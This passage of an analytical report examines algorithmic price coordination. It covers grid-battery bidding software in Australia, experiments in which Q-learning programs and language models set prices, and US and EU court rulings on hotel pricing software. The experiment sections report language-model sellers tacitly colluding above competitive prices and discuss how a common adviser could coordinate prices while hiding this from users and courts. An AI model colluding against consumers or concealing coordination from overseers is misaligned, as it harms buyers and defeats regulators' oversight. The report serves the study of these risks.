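For Tesla, the real groups explained 19.6% of the missed gains and the random groups explained 13.2% on average, so about two thirds of the apparent effect also appears among batteries that don't share software. The gap is wider for Fluence, at 9.7% against 2.1%. The random groups also weren't matched to the real ones on how much power they were selling at that moment. Batteries with the same software bid alike, so they may sell at the same time more often. They would then lose more from a lower price, and would seem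 to explain more of the missed gains even if the software ignored their profits.

The study's results are also the opposite of what hindsight would produce. A sale can look profitable only because the price later fell, and if that explained the effect, it would be strongest in bids submitted long before the auction. For Tesla, joint profit instead explains 19.8% of the missed gains in bids submitted less than 15 minutes ahead and none in those submitted more than an hour ahead.

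The study also checks whether its method detects coordination where it should exist. An owner with two batteries in a region should count the profits of both. For Tesla's users, the estimated weight is 1, as expected, and it explains 12.4% of the missed gains. This is only mildly reassuring, because the method tends to produce an estimate of 1 anyway. Fluence's users rarely own two batteries in the same region, so the check is not very informative for them.

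Private costs are harder to rule out. Tesla mentions warranty limits on how much owners use their batteries, and contracts that reserve power for the grid. One of these contracts covers the Victorian Big Battery, which is in the study. For two of Tesla's four share ranges above 30%, no fixed cost per megawatt-hour could explain the missed gains as well as joint profit does. For Fluence, a cost of $8 to $28 would be enough, depending on the range. The study compares these figures with $11, the most that its estimated value of stored energy changed when the calculation was made finer or coarser. But this measures only numerical precision, and the model's error in future prices could be much larger. A half-full battery's energy is often worth about $130 per megawatt-hour in the evening, so an error of 6% to 22% in that value could account for the Fluence result.

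Some of the separate owners may also not be true rivals. Three of Tesla's Victorian batteries are part of the Melbourne Renewable Energy Hub, but the study lists two under Equis and one under SEC Energy. In Queensland, the state government owns both CleanCo and Stanwell, which each have a Tesla battery. Queensland and Victoria account for 73% of the intervals behind the main result.

### Design, learning or a shared forecast

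The study was done without access to the software's code and has no evidence about what the owners knew. An owner can see its own bids and look up its competitors' past ones, which is far more than a hotel or landlord can see. But the owner would need a model like the study's to tell whether the software had passed up a profitable sale, and even then it wouldn't know why.

If the software does coordinate bids, it has no obvious need to punish owners who deviate, because it submits the bids itself and they can deviate only by overriding it. The study argues that overriding it is difficult, and half of the relevant bids arrived less than eight minutes before the auction, too late for a trader to rewrite many of them by hand. But Fluence (2026) told the government that its customers' traders "can and do often" add constraints and overrides during the day, and cited volatile days in June 2025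 as evidence of human control. The study excludes four days that month because of their extreme prices, so Fluence's example may be weak evidence about the ordinary evenings in the sample. Overrides are probably uncommon on those evenings, although the limits that traders set in advance still affect every bid.

Shared software could produce the pattern in several ways. One is that a provider deliberately designed it to maximise its clients' joint profit. This would be a strange risk to take when the batteries seem to gain so little, although the gains could grow with the fleet. An auditor could inspect the code to see whether other clients' profits enter the calculation. The auditor could also run the software for one battery while changing only whether a neighbouring battery is another client. If that changes the bid, the software is treating clients differently from other competitors.

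The software might instead have learned to hold back power without anyone intending it. Suppose a forecasting model learns from evenings when many batteries with the same software sold at once and the price fell sharply. If the model attributed the whole fall to a single battery, it would overestimate that battery's effect on the price, and the software would sell too little. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that rental software could make a similar mistake. An auditor could retrain the model on simulated evenings when only one battery changes its sales, and check whether the software still holds back power.

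Fluence says Mosaic uses machine learning to forecast prices, then chooses bids within the trader's rules, the market's rules and the equipment's limits. The company contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. This suggests that some kinds of learning are less likely in Mosaic, but its price forecasts can still contain the kind of mistake described above.

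The simplest explanation is that clients share a forecast that is sometimes wrong. If the software forecasts too high a price at 8 pm, all its batteries will hold back too much energy at 6 pm. To test this, an auditor could give each battery an independent forecast and see whether the pattern disappears. The auditor could also study batteries that switch provider. If the software protects its clients, the remaining clients should compete harder against a battery that leaves.

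Some evidence counts against full coordination. WattClarity's *Battery Storage* describes an analysis by Franz David Schaefer, who found that Australian batteries may be driving up their own midday charging costs. Software that maximised its clients' joint profit would try to avoid this by spreading out their purchases. However, Schaefer's analysis covers the whole fleet, so one provider's clients could still be coordinating.

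### What the companies and regulators say

Neither Tesla nor Fluence appears to have responded publicly to the study, but both had made submissions to the government in January 2026, before it came out. Tesla argued that its software can't coordinate with others without explicit human input, but also supported independent checks that the algorithm treats each owner's battery separately. Fluence argued that existing law already prohibits collusion and that new rules for bidding systems are unnecessary. Chan (2021) had concluded in *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law* that the law did not prohibit algorithmic collusion in this market.

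Both companies also argued that batteries increase competition because many new firms own them. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* makes a similar case, and price trends offer some support. Leitch (2026), in *The great big solar soak*, reports that evening prices are falling as batteries spread. Vorrath (2026), in *Significant shift*, cites a report which found that a near tripling of battery capacity and more diverse ownership of solar and wind farms were lowering prices. Batteries can lower prices overall even if those that share software lower them less than they could. Counting owners may also overstate how much batteries compete, because battery capacity in Queensland and Victoria is more than twice as concentrated among software providers as among owners.

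Regulators had worried about this before the study appeared. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, described pricing algorithms as already pervasive in the market. It also warned that AI tools and the growing amount of market data create ideal conditions for algorithms to settle on higher prices without communicating, according to Renew Economy's *Home batteries v AI-collusion*. Staff wrote the paper in July 2024, but the commission did not release it until September 2025, according to WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* (2025). By then, AEMO had been publishing each battery's stored energy for two months.

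Renew Economy also reports that the paper described detecting collusion as prohibitively expensive and restricting automatic bidding as impractical. The study makes detection look more feasible, since it recalculated prices with public data and open-source software. Renew Economy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* explains that the commission's staff put more hope in home batteries, which can sell when prices rise and so make collusion less profitable. In its *Submission in response to the AER’s consultation paper*, the Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer group, asked the Australian Energy Regulator to monitor the risk of implicit collusion from AI bidding and to seek stronger powers against market manipulation.

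## Experiments with learning agents and language models

The battery study had to rely on public bids because outsiders can't switch off the shared software to see how prices change. Researchers can do that in an experiment, where they also control what each seller sees and whose software it uses, and can rerun the same market many times. The drawback is that the sellers are programs and the markets are invented.

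### Hiding demand from learning programs

Wang and Ye tested simple pricing programs in the two-firm market used to illustrate the theory of upper censorship. A third party sees whether each period is busy or quiet. Depending on the treatment, it tells both firms the truth, tells them nothing, or reports all busy periods and some quiet ones as busy.

The programs use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price. A situation consists of both firms' last prices and, if the third party sends messages, the last message and the current one. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

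new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

If the old estimate is 20, the program has just earned 8, the best estimate in the new situation is 18 and δ is 0.9, the estimate rises to about 20.6. In each period, the program either charges the price with the highest estimate or picks a price at random. At first it always picks at random, and the chance of a random pick halves about every 173,000 periods.

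The programs could choose from 11 prices between 0 and 5. Wang and Ye varied δ from 0.50 to 0.99 and ran each setting 1,000 times. A run normally ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. A hotel that changed its rate once a day would need about 270 years for those periods alone, so the results show what the programs eventually learn, not what a firm would see in practice.

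Upper censorship earned the firms more than full disclosure at every value of δ. The comparison is biased towards censorship, because Wang and Ye tried nine versions of it, each with a different chance of reporting a quiet period truthfully, and compared only the best with full disclosure. The best version also differed from the one that is best in theory. More patient firms can in theory cope with more truthful messages, but the patient programs earned more when the third party told the truth about quiet periods less often.

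The simulations also reversed the predicted effect of disclosure. In theory, firms do better with no disclosure when δ is below about 0.59 and with full disclosure when it is above that. In the simulations, impatient programs (low δ) earned more with full disclosure, and patient programs earned more with none.

### Why patient programs may do better with less information

Wang and Ye don't test what causes this reversal, but the size of the programs' tables is a plausible explanation. A program that receives no messages has 121 situations to learn about, one for each pair of last prices. Adding the last message and the current one raises this to 484. Each program makes about 250,000 random choices, an average of 188 for each entry in the small table and 47 for each entry in the large one.

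A program with more information may therefore learn less well. A patient program earns less if it fails to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Even a small loss could cause the reversal, since in theory full disclosure raises patient firms' joint profit only from 16 to 17. Poor learning could accidentally keep prices high when the program is impatient, because it may not discover that undercutting is profitable.

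An easy test would be to send the uninformed programs the result of a coin flip as their message. Their tables would be as large as the informed programs' tables, but they would still have no information about demand. If the reversal disappeared, table size would be the likely cause. One of the paper's robustness checks comes close, using a noisy signal whose accuracy can be as low as just over half, but Wang and Ye report only that upper censorship earns more than such signals.

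The other robustness check uses differentiated products, so a small price cut no longer wins every customer. The reversal remains, which makes it less likely that the all-or-nothing market causes it. However, the tables are the same size as before, and neither check varies how fast the programs learn or how long they explore.

Wang and Ye conclude that restricting information sharing could strengthen collusion among patient algorithms, which seems too strong a lesson for real markets. Their uninformed firms know nothing about current demand, whereas a landlord that loses access to competitors' data still sees its own applications and vacancies. The two algorithms also see each other's last prices in every treatment, so any deviation is visible even when demand is hidden.

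### Training a mediator that agents can refuse

A mediator can act for its users instead of sending messages. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained such a mediator alongside the agents it served. Each agent first decides whether to let the mediator act for it, and those that decline act for themselves.

In one of their games, three agents each have one unit, which they can keep or contribute to a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all three. Compared with a game in which everyone keeps their unit, the agents gain or lose these amounts:

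| Number of contributors | Gain of each contributor | Gain of each agent that keeps its unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | – |

An agent does better by keeping its unit whatever the others do, just as a hotel may gain by undercutting competitors that charge a high price.

A mediator that only maximises its members' total gain will contribute for them whenever at least two agents have joined. The third agent then prefers to stay out, because it gains 4/3 that way and 1 by joining.

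Ivanov and colleagues train the mediator under two constraints. On average, a member must do at least as well inside the group as outside, and an agent that stays out must do no better than it would by joining. If members would do better by leaving, the mediator gives their rewards extra weight during training. If an outsider does better than it would by joining, the mediator counts that outsider's reward against its own objective.

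The best solution in this game is for the mediator to contribute only 75% of the time when it has two members. The outsider's expected gain is then 1, the same as if it joined. The trained mediator came close, contributing 77% of the time.

The agents scored 0.01 without a mediator, 0.65 with an unconstrained mediator and 0.89 with a constrained one, on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody contributes). With ten agents, they scored close to 0 with the unconstrained mediator and 0.83 with the constrained one.

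In a ten-round version with three agents, the length of the commitment mattered even more. The constrained mediator scored 0.48 when agents could leave after every round and 0.99 when they had to join for the whole game. The unconstrained mediator scored 0.96 when agents had to join for the whole game.

A pricing hub could use similar methods. It could wait to coordinate fully until every competitor has joined, much like Harrington's hypothetical contract, which supplies software only if enough firms sign up. It could also sell long subscriptions. But agents that join the mediator studied by Ivanov and colleagues can't disobey it, and it has no information that its members lack. Ivanov and colleagues leave mediators that have more information, and mediators that only give advice, to future work.

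### Language models that choose to delegate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested mediators on six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models played four games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. In the mediator treatment, each model designed a mediator, the players voted on the designs, and each player then decided whether to let the winning mediator act for it.

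In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A good mediator cooperates if both players delegate to it and defects if only one does. Delegating is then safe, because a player that delegates gets 2 points if the other does too, and otherwise at least 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

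The researchers compared mediators with other ways of encouraging cooperation. They also simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common. A score of 0 means that everyone defects, and a score of 1 means that everyone cooperates.

| Setting | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no help | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game with the same players | 0.59 | 0.99 |
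| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The average for mediators combines very different scores from individual models. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.87, but the much older GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have helped it.

The models could read the mediator's complete plan before they delegated, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models would trust a mediator whose plan is hidden. A manager who buys pricing software can't read its complete plan. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion against everyone else.

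### When one seller can't see the other's prices

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, come closer to the problem of hidden deviations. They start with a simple model of two sellers. Let D be the profit from undercutting, C the profit from keeping to the high price, and N the profit under normal competition. If the other seller detects an undercut with probability ρ, keeping to the high price is worthwhile when

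δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

For the two seafront hotels, with D = 100, C = 50 and N = 0, this becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ), the same condition as before. If only one seller can see its rival's prices, that seller is the one more tempted to cheat, because its rival may not notice.

The researchers then had language models set prices in a market with slightly differentiated products. Each seller was a copy of a mid-sized DeepSeek model that received its own past prices, sales and profits but not the demand formula. Costs were $1, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was about $1.92. The researchers ran each treatment ten times.

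When both sellers could see each other's past prices and the instructions told them to care about future profits, they settled at about $1.80, 22% above the competitive price. When only one seller could see the other's past prices, the average price fell to about $1.58, 7% above the competitive price. In a typical run, the seller without the data stayed at $1.60 and didn't respond when its rival tried charging more. The rival then settled at $1.55.

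This fits the model's prediction, but poor detection may not be the main reason. With the experiment's demand formula and the sellers' discount factor of 0.95, the condition above implies that a 2% chance of detection per period would be enough to sustain a price of $1.80. A price cut also clearly affected the other seller's sales, which fell by about 9% when the informed seller charged $1.55 instead of $1.60. Demand had no random variation that could have hidden the drop. The uninformed seller may not have worked out what the drop meant, or that a higher price was available.

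With GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, unequal data lowered the average price by about the same amount, but from a much higher level. Prices averaged 57% above the competitive level when both sellers had the data and 42% above when only one did. Both averages are above the monopoly price, which would maximize the sellers' joint profit. If both sellers had charged the average price in each case, unequal data would have raised their profits by about a third, because it brought the price closer to the monopoly level.

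### Could a hub supply the missing data?

In theory, a hub that saw both sellers' prices could restore the collusion by detecting and punishing undercuts itself. It could also recommend a high price from the start, which would solve the problem of the seller that stayed at $1.60.

Keppo and colleagues don't test this, or a market where neither seller can see the other's prices, which would be the natural starting point for studying a hub. Sellers might compete harder when both are uninformed than when only one is, or both might leave their prices alone because neither knows it could profit by undercutting.

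Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for the RealPage settlement, which restricts the use of competitors' confidential data. Their experiment is only loosely comparable, because it hides rivals' prices from a seller. RealPage's landlords could already look up advertised rents, and the confidential data went to the software. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when an intermediary, rather than a competitor, loses information.

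A hub might also write the instructions that its users' software follows. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, two patient sellers lowered their price from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. If one extra instruction can lower prices this much, an auditor should check a vendor's prompts as well as its data.

### Sharing a model without sharing data

Firms that use the same vendor may share a model, their data or both. Two hotels could run separate copies of the same model, each on its own records, or they could pool their records and use two different models. If prices rise when both use the same service, it matters which kind of sharing is responsible, because a ban on pooling data would not stop the hotels from sharing a model.

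Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, isolates the effect of the language model. Four sellers could see all past prices but had none of their rivals' private data. The sellers ran on the cheapest model from each of four providers, with one, two or all four models in a market. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

Lee scores profit from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. These are some of the averages:

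| Sellers' models | Average score | Average price (competitive 1.33, monopoly 2.05) |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Sharing a model was neither necessary nor sufficient for profitable collusion. The Gemini and Claude mixture earned more than either model alone. Four GPT sellers kept changing their prices, which often drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost too many customers. The average across all markets was 0.31 with mixed models and 0.40 with a single model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

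Copies of the same model can act alike without communicating. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then usually fell for about 30 periods before settling.

Sellers did little to deter rivals from undercutting these high prices. After period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the period after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. High prices may therefore have lasted partly because few sellers tried a large cut, and a competitor that experimented more might have ended the arrangement.

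Lee's competitive price for four sellers also casts doubt on a finding by Keppo and colleagues that more sellers break up collusion. They report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they compare every market with the two-seller competitive price of $1.47, while their demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.33 with four sellers and $1.31 with five. Against these benchmarks, prices were about 23% too high with four sellers and 15% with five, so four sellers kept prices about as far above the competitive level as two did.

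### Making the same mistakes

A shared model can also raise prices without any threat of punishment, because it makes the same mistakes for everyone who uses it. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) studies two firms whose algorithms predict whether each customer will pay full price or needs a discount.

Suppose two hotels each use an algorithm that is right about 80% of guests. A guest who would pay full price then has a 20% chance of getting an unnecessary discount from either hotel alone. If the hotels' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them offers this guest a discount is 36%. If they use the same algorithm, the chance is only 20%. For a guest who can't afford full price, sharing an algorithm raises the chance that neither hotel offers a discount from 4% to 20%. Both kinds of guest are worse off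 when the hotels make the same mistakes.

Firms may gain so much from sharing an algorithm that they prefer it to more accurate independent ones. Suppose that three quarters of customers would pay full price, that a full-price sale earns three times as much as a discounted one, and that only 10% of those willing to pay full price choose the more expensive firm when prices differ. Under the paper's payoffs, both firms then earn slightly more with a shared algorithm that is right 60% of the time than with independent ones that are right 70% of the time.

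The two firms might struggle to move to the worse algorithm without help, since a firm that switched alone would lose accuracy without gaining the benefit of shared mistakes. A common vendor could switch both at once.

Firms can also make similar mistakes without a vendor. Jo and colleagues trained a separate model for each of two firms to predict people's incomes from census data, using a different half of the training data for each. When both firms used a simple statistical method, their predictions were less accurate than with a more complex one, but their errors were more alike, and at some prices both firms earned more.

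This is worrying for rules that focus on pooled data. It also means that similar prices are poor evidence that a hub is protecting its users from one another. A shared forecast, for example, could explain the Australian batteries' bids.

### An experiment on hidden coordination

In none of these six studies does one model have several rivals' private data while the rivals' price cuts are hidden from its users. An experiment could test this with four hotels, each managed by a language model. Each manager would see only its own bookings and prices and an adviser's recommended rate, which it could ignore. Demand would vary enough that a manager who lost guests to a competitor's secret discount couldn't distinguish this from a slow week.

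The managers would see the same things in every treatment. Only the adviser would change:

| Adviser | Records the adviser sees | What the treatment measures |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of one model for each hotel | That hotel's bookings | The effect of a shared model alone |
| A separate copy for each hotel | All hotels' bookings | The added effect of pooled data on demand |
| One adviser for all hotels | All hotels' bookings | The added effect of a common adviser |
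| A separate copy for each hotel | All hotels' bookings and prices | What separate advisers do when they can spot undercutting |
| One adviser for all hotels | All hotels' bookings and prices | The effect of a hub that can spot undercutting |

The researchers would tell each adviser to maximise the profit of the hotel it is currently advising. In one further treatment, they would tell the common adviser to maximise the hotels' joint profit. If the experiment couldn't detect coordination in that treatment, it would be unlikely to detect a subtler kind. Repeating the separate-adviser treatments with a different model for each hotel would show how much any coordination depends on the advisers sharing a model.

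To show hidden coordination, an experiment would have to find higher prices with a common adviser than with separate advisers that have access to the same records. Without that comparison, high prices could be due to better information or the model's own tendencies.

The researchers would also need to test how the hub responds to a secret discount. They could make one hotel cut its rate by 10% for several weeks without telling the others and, in matching runs, weaken demand until the other hotels lose as many bookings as they lost to the discount. A hub that polices its users would respond differently to the discount than to the weak demand, for example by recommending lower rates to the other hotels, and its response would make the discount unprofitable. If the hub did not respond to the discount, the high prices would look more like those in Lee's markets, where sellers rarely retaliated.

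Finally, the coordination would have to be hidden from the managers. To check this, the researchers could give one manager's complete records to another language model and ask whether a competitor had secretly cut its rate and whether the hotels shared an adviser. If its answers were no better than guesses, the manager probably couldn't have known either.

Such an experiment would need many more runs than these studies used. If results varied as much between runs as they did in Lee's all-Gemini markets, 20 runs per treatment would reliably detect only differences of at least about a third of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Detecting a difference of a tenth of the gap would take about 220 runs per treatment, as many as in Lee's whole experiment.

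## Hotel rooms, the courts and rules for pricing software

A court can't rerun a hotel market with different software to see how prices change, and at the start of a lawsuit it doesn't look at evidence. When a defendant asks an American judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a violation. The case moves to discovery, when the defendants have to hand over documents and perhaps code, only if the judge doesn't dismiss it.

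Two federal appeals courts have ruled on whether lawsuits over GuestRev, a program that recommends hotel room rates, could proceed. Cendyn, a technology company, licenses the program. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by guests of casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived a lawsuit by guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City. Caesars was a defendant in both.

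### What the guests alleged

According to the complaint described by Judge Bea (2025) in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Las Vegas hotels continuously sent their own non-public prices and occupancy to GuestRev, which recommended rates at least once a day. GuestRev also took account of competitors' prices, but these were public and collected by another Cendyn tool. The guests didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

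According to the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Atlantic City guests alleged that the software processed each hotel's non-public data together with its competitors' and used the result to update every hotel's rates several times a day.

| | Las Vegas complaint | Atlantic City complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Non-public data | Each hotel sent its own, with no alleged pooling | The software pooled all the hotels' data |
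| Acceptance of recommended rates | 90% | 90% |
| Overriding a rate | Staff needed special permission | Staff needed special permission, and Cendyn scored each hotel on its overrides |
| When the hotels adopted the software | Between 2004 and about 2014 | Between 2004 and 2018 |
| Prices | Higher after adoption | Higher at nearly all the hotels from 2018, while occupancy fell |
| Claim on appeal | The separate licences together raised prices | The hotels agreed among themselves to follow the software |

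The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In the Las Vegas case, it came from Cendyn's marketing, and a vendor has an obvious reason to advertise that its clients trust its advice. The record didn't show how often the defendant hotels accepted Cendyn's recommended rates.

The Atlantic City guests had more detail on prices. Between 2017 and 2019, the defendants' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, though general inflation of about 14% over those three years accounts for part of the increase. But at Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, prices showed no clear trend and occupancy mostly rose, so it may have taken guests from the others. A new competitor would normally push rates down, however.

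### Why one case failed and the other survived

The Las Vegas guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another to license the software and follow its recommendations. A trial judge dismissed this claim for lack of supporting facts, and the guests abandoned it during the appeal. Their remaining argument was that the hotels' separate licences had together raised prices.

The difference matters under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors on prices is illegal "per se", meaning the court doesn't consider its effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The guests wanted the court to judge Cendyn's licences this way.

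The Ninth Circuit held that the licences didn't restrain competition for hotel rooms, so it had nothing to weigh. They neither required a hotel to charge the recommended rate nor stopped it from using other software. Bea compares Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. Each hotel might then charge extra for a later check-out, but each would still want to win the others' guests.

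This comparison fits a tool that forecasts demand better than one that recommends prices. Guests' sleeping habits are the same whatever the hotel next door does, but the most profitable room rate depends on what that hotel charges. An adviser that recommends rates to both hotels can take this into account in a way a research firm can't.

The court also held that Cendyn, like a tax adviser, wasn't a supplier to the hotels in the relevant legal sense, because its software isn't an input into the production of hotel rooms. The American Antitrust Institute, which supported the guests, objected in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that this holding creates a new category of agreements exempt from the rule of reason. The U.S. Department of Justice had also backed the guests in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants*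 (2024).

In the Atlantic City case, the Third Circuit had to decide whether the guests had alleged enough to suggest an agreement among the hotels. Similar prices alone are not enough, because competitors often react to the same conditions in the same way, so courts look for "plus factors", additional facts that make an agreement more likely. The court found several. The hotels had a motive, after years of financial trouble following the 2008 recession. They allegedly exchanged confidential data through the software. They also kept their rates high when, in the court's view, each would have gained by cutting them.

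This last point relies on the economics of casinos. The court cites state reports that casinos brought in about 55% of the industry's revenue in 2019 and rooms about 19%, so an empty room can also mean lost casino revenue. The court reasoned that a hotel with falling occupancy should have cut its rates unless it was confident that its competitors would keep theirs high. It could think of no explanation other than collusion.

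A hotel can profit from charging more and filling fewer rooms even without collusion. If it rents 95 rooms at $125 instead of 100 rooms at $100, its room revenue rises from $10,000 to $11,875. It loses money only if the five missing guests would each have brought in more than $375 of profit elsewhere in the building. Software that is good at finding guests who will pay more could therefore produce the same figures as a cartel. But a hotel that cut its rate while the others kept theirs high might have gained far more than five guests, so the court had some reason to find it suspicious that none of the established hotels seems to have tried this.

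The two courts differ most clearly on this point. The Las Vegas guests had also argued that the software led hotels to rent fewer rooms at higher prices instead of filling them. Bea replied that economists expect any firm to maximise its profit, and that doing so is not anticompetitive.

Despite the different outcomes, both say that the freedom to reject a recommendation doesn't protect competitors that have agreed to follow it. Bea notes that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, and leaves open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to an outsider. That question matters more for petrol stations and grid batteries than for hotels, because their software often acts without anyone's approval.

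Lawyers disagree about how far the rulings conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) says the Third Circuit broke from the Ninth. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* calls the Third Circuit's decision the first by an appeals court to directly address what a hub-and-spoke complaint about a pricing algorithm must contain. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that such claims can survive only if competitors allegedly contributed non-public data to a common pool.

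Even that distinction is hard to apply. The New Jersey trial judge dismissed the Atlantic City complaint partly because it didn't allege that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The Third Circuit found that allegation in several paragraphs of the same complaint. It added that guests can't be expected to explain how proprietary software works before discovery.

Neither court decided how Cendyn's software works. The Ninth Circuit ruled on a complaint that didn't allege pooling, and the Third Circuit said it was drawing no conclusions about the software. The same program could have pooled data in both cities or in neither.

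The Las Vegas case ended when the Supreme Court declined to review it on 20 April 2026, after the full Ninth Circuit had refused to rehear it in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. That was three months before the Third Circuit's ruling, when no other appeals court had disagreed with the Ninth Circuit. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, suggest that the new ruling could lead to Supreme Court review. The Third Circuit sent the Atlantic City case back to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence for their allegations.

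### When the users don't know

The Atlantic City complaint alleges that each hotel knew its recommended rates relied on its competitors' confidential data, and that its competitors knew this too. Cendyn allegedly told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, it would generate much higher prices than each could achieve independently. A former Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged casino-hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

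If the hotels don't know what the software does, there may be no agreement between them. Suppose that the two seafront hotels license a model that secretly maximises their joint profit, and both managers think it only forecasts demand. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires something like a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", a phrase the Third Circuit quotes from earlier cases, and the managers haven't made one. The vendor knows about the scheme but can't form an agreement with itself. Its licences are agreements, but under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning they don't restrain competition for hotel rooms. The Act's separate rules on monopolies apply to a single firm, but they would be hard to apply to a vendor that doesn't sell hotel rooms.

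The Third Circuit ends its opinion with a comparison by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She reasoned that if a man named Bob may not collect competitors' confidential pricing strategies and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. But firms that confide in Bob presumably know he advises their competitors, while a manager who buys software may not know what it does for other clients or even who they are.

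The law therefore gives vendors a reason to tell their clients less. If a vendor advertises the benefits of uniform adoption, it creates evidence against everyone involved. It may achieve the same prices without mentioning competitors, and its clients then have a truthful defence.

Some cases will be difficult even if the users do know. Harrington points out that when a manufacturer discusses retail prices with competing shops, the conversation itself is suspicious, but a pricing company discusses prices with its clients as part of its job. To suggest an agreement, the evidence would have to show more than these discussions, for example that the vendor told each client that the software would produce prices above the competitive level, encouraged the client to charge them, and made clear that it was telling the others the same.

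Harrington also rejects plaintiffs' common argument that no firm would give a vendor its confidential data unless it knew that its competitors were doing so too. A hotel might benefit from the vendor's expertise even if no competitor subscribed, so handing over data can be a sensible independent decision. The Third Circuit is more skeptical, saying that firms rarely have a legitimate reason to give competitors the benefit of sensitive data in the circumstances the guests allege. Harrington seems right that sharing data with a vendor proves little by itself, but the guests in the Atlantic City case also allege that each hotel knew what the others were doing.

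Courts have long tolerated high prices that competitors reach without an agreement. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, gives two reasons: similar prices are ambiguous evidence, and the available remedies, such as having judges regulate prices, would do more harm than good. Sethi argues that pricing algorithms help courts with both problems, which is plausible for software that an investigator can rerun. A judge can't sensibly order a hotel manager to forget how a competitor will react to a price cut, but could order a vendor to remove that calculation from its program and have someone verify the change.

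### Common advisers in EU law

EU competition law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, competitors knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing, even if they never promise each other anything.

The Court of Justice considered a common adviser in *VM Remonts* (2016). Three companies had bid to supply food to schools in the Latvian town of Jūrmala. The same outside adviser worked on all three bids and used one company's prices to calculate the other two bids. The Court had to decide whether the company whose prices the adviser had used was responsible for what the adviser did.

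The Court held that a firm is liable for an independent adviser's collusion only if the firm directed or controlled the adviser, knew about the scheme and intended to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk.

In the same year, the Court ruled on Eturas, the booking system that capped travel agents' discounts. It held that agencies that knew of the director's message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. But the Court did not accept the sent message alone as proof that an agency knew about it.

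A hotel that doesn't know its software coordinates prices could therefore escape liability in the EU as well. But it can be liable for coordination it could have foreseen, so it has a reason to ask questions. If the vendor's brochure promises to end price wars among its clients, a manager can't safely ignore it. The vendor is also easier to hold liable once some of its users are colluding, since AC-Treuhand was held liable for helping cartels in a market where it sold nothing.

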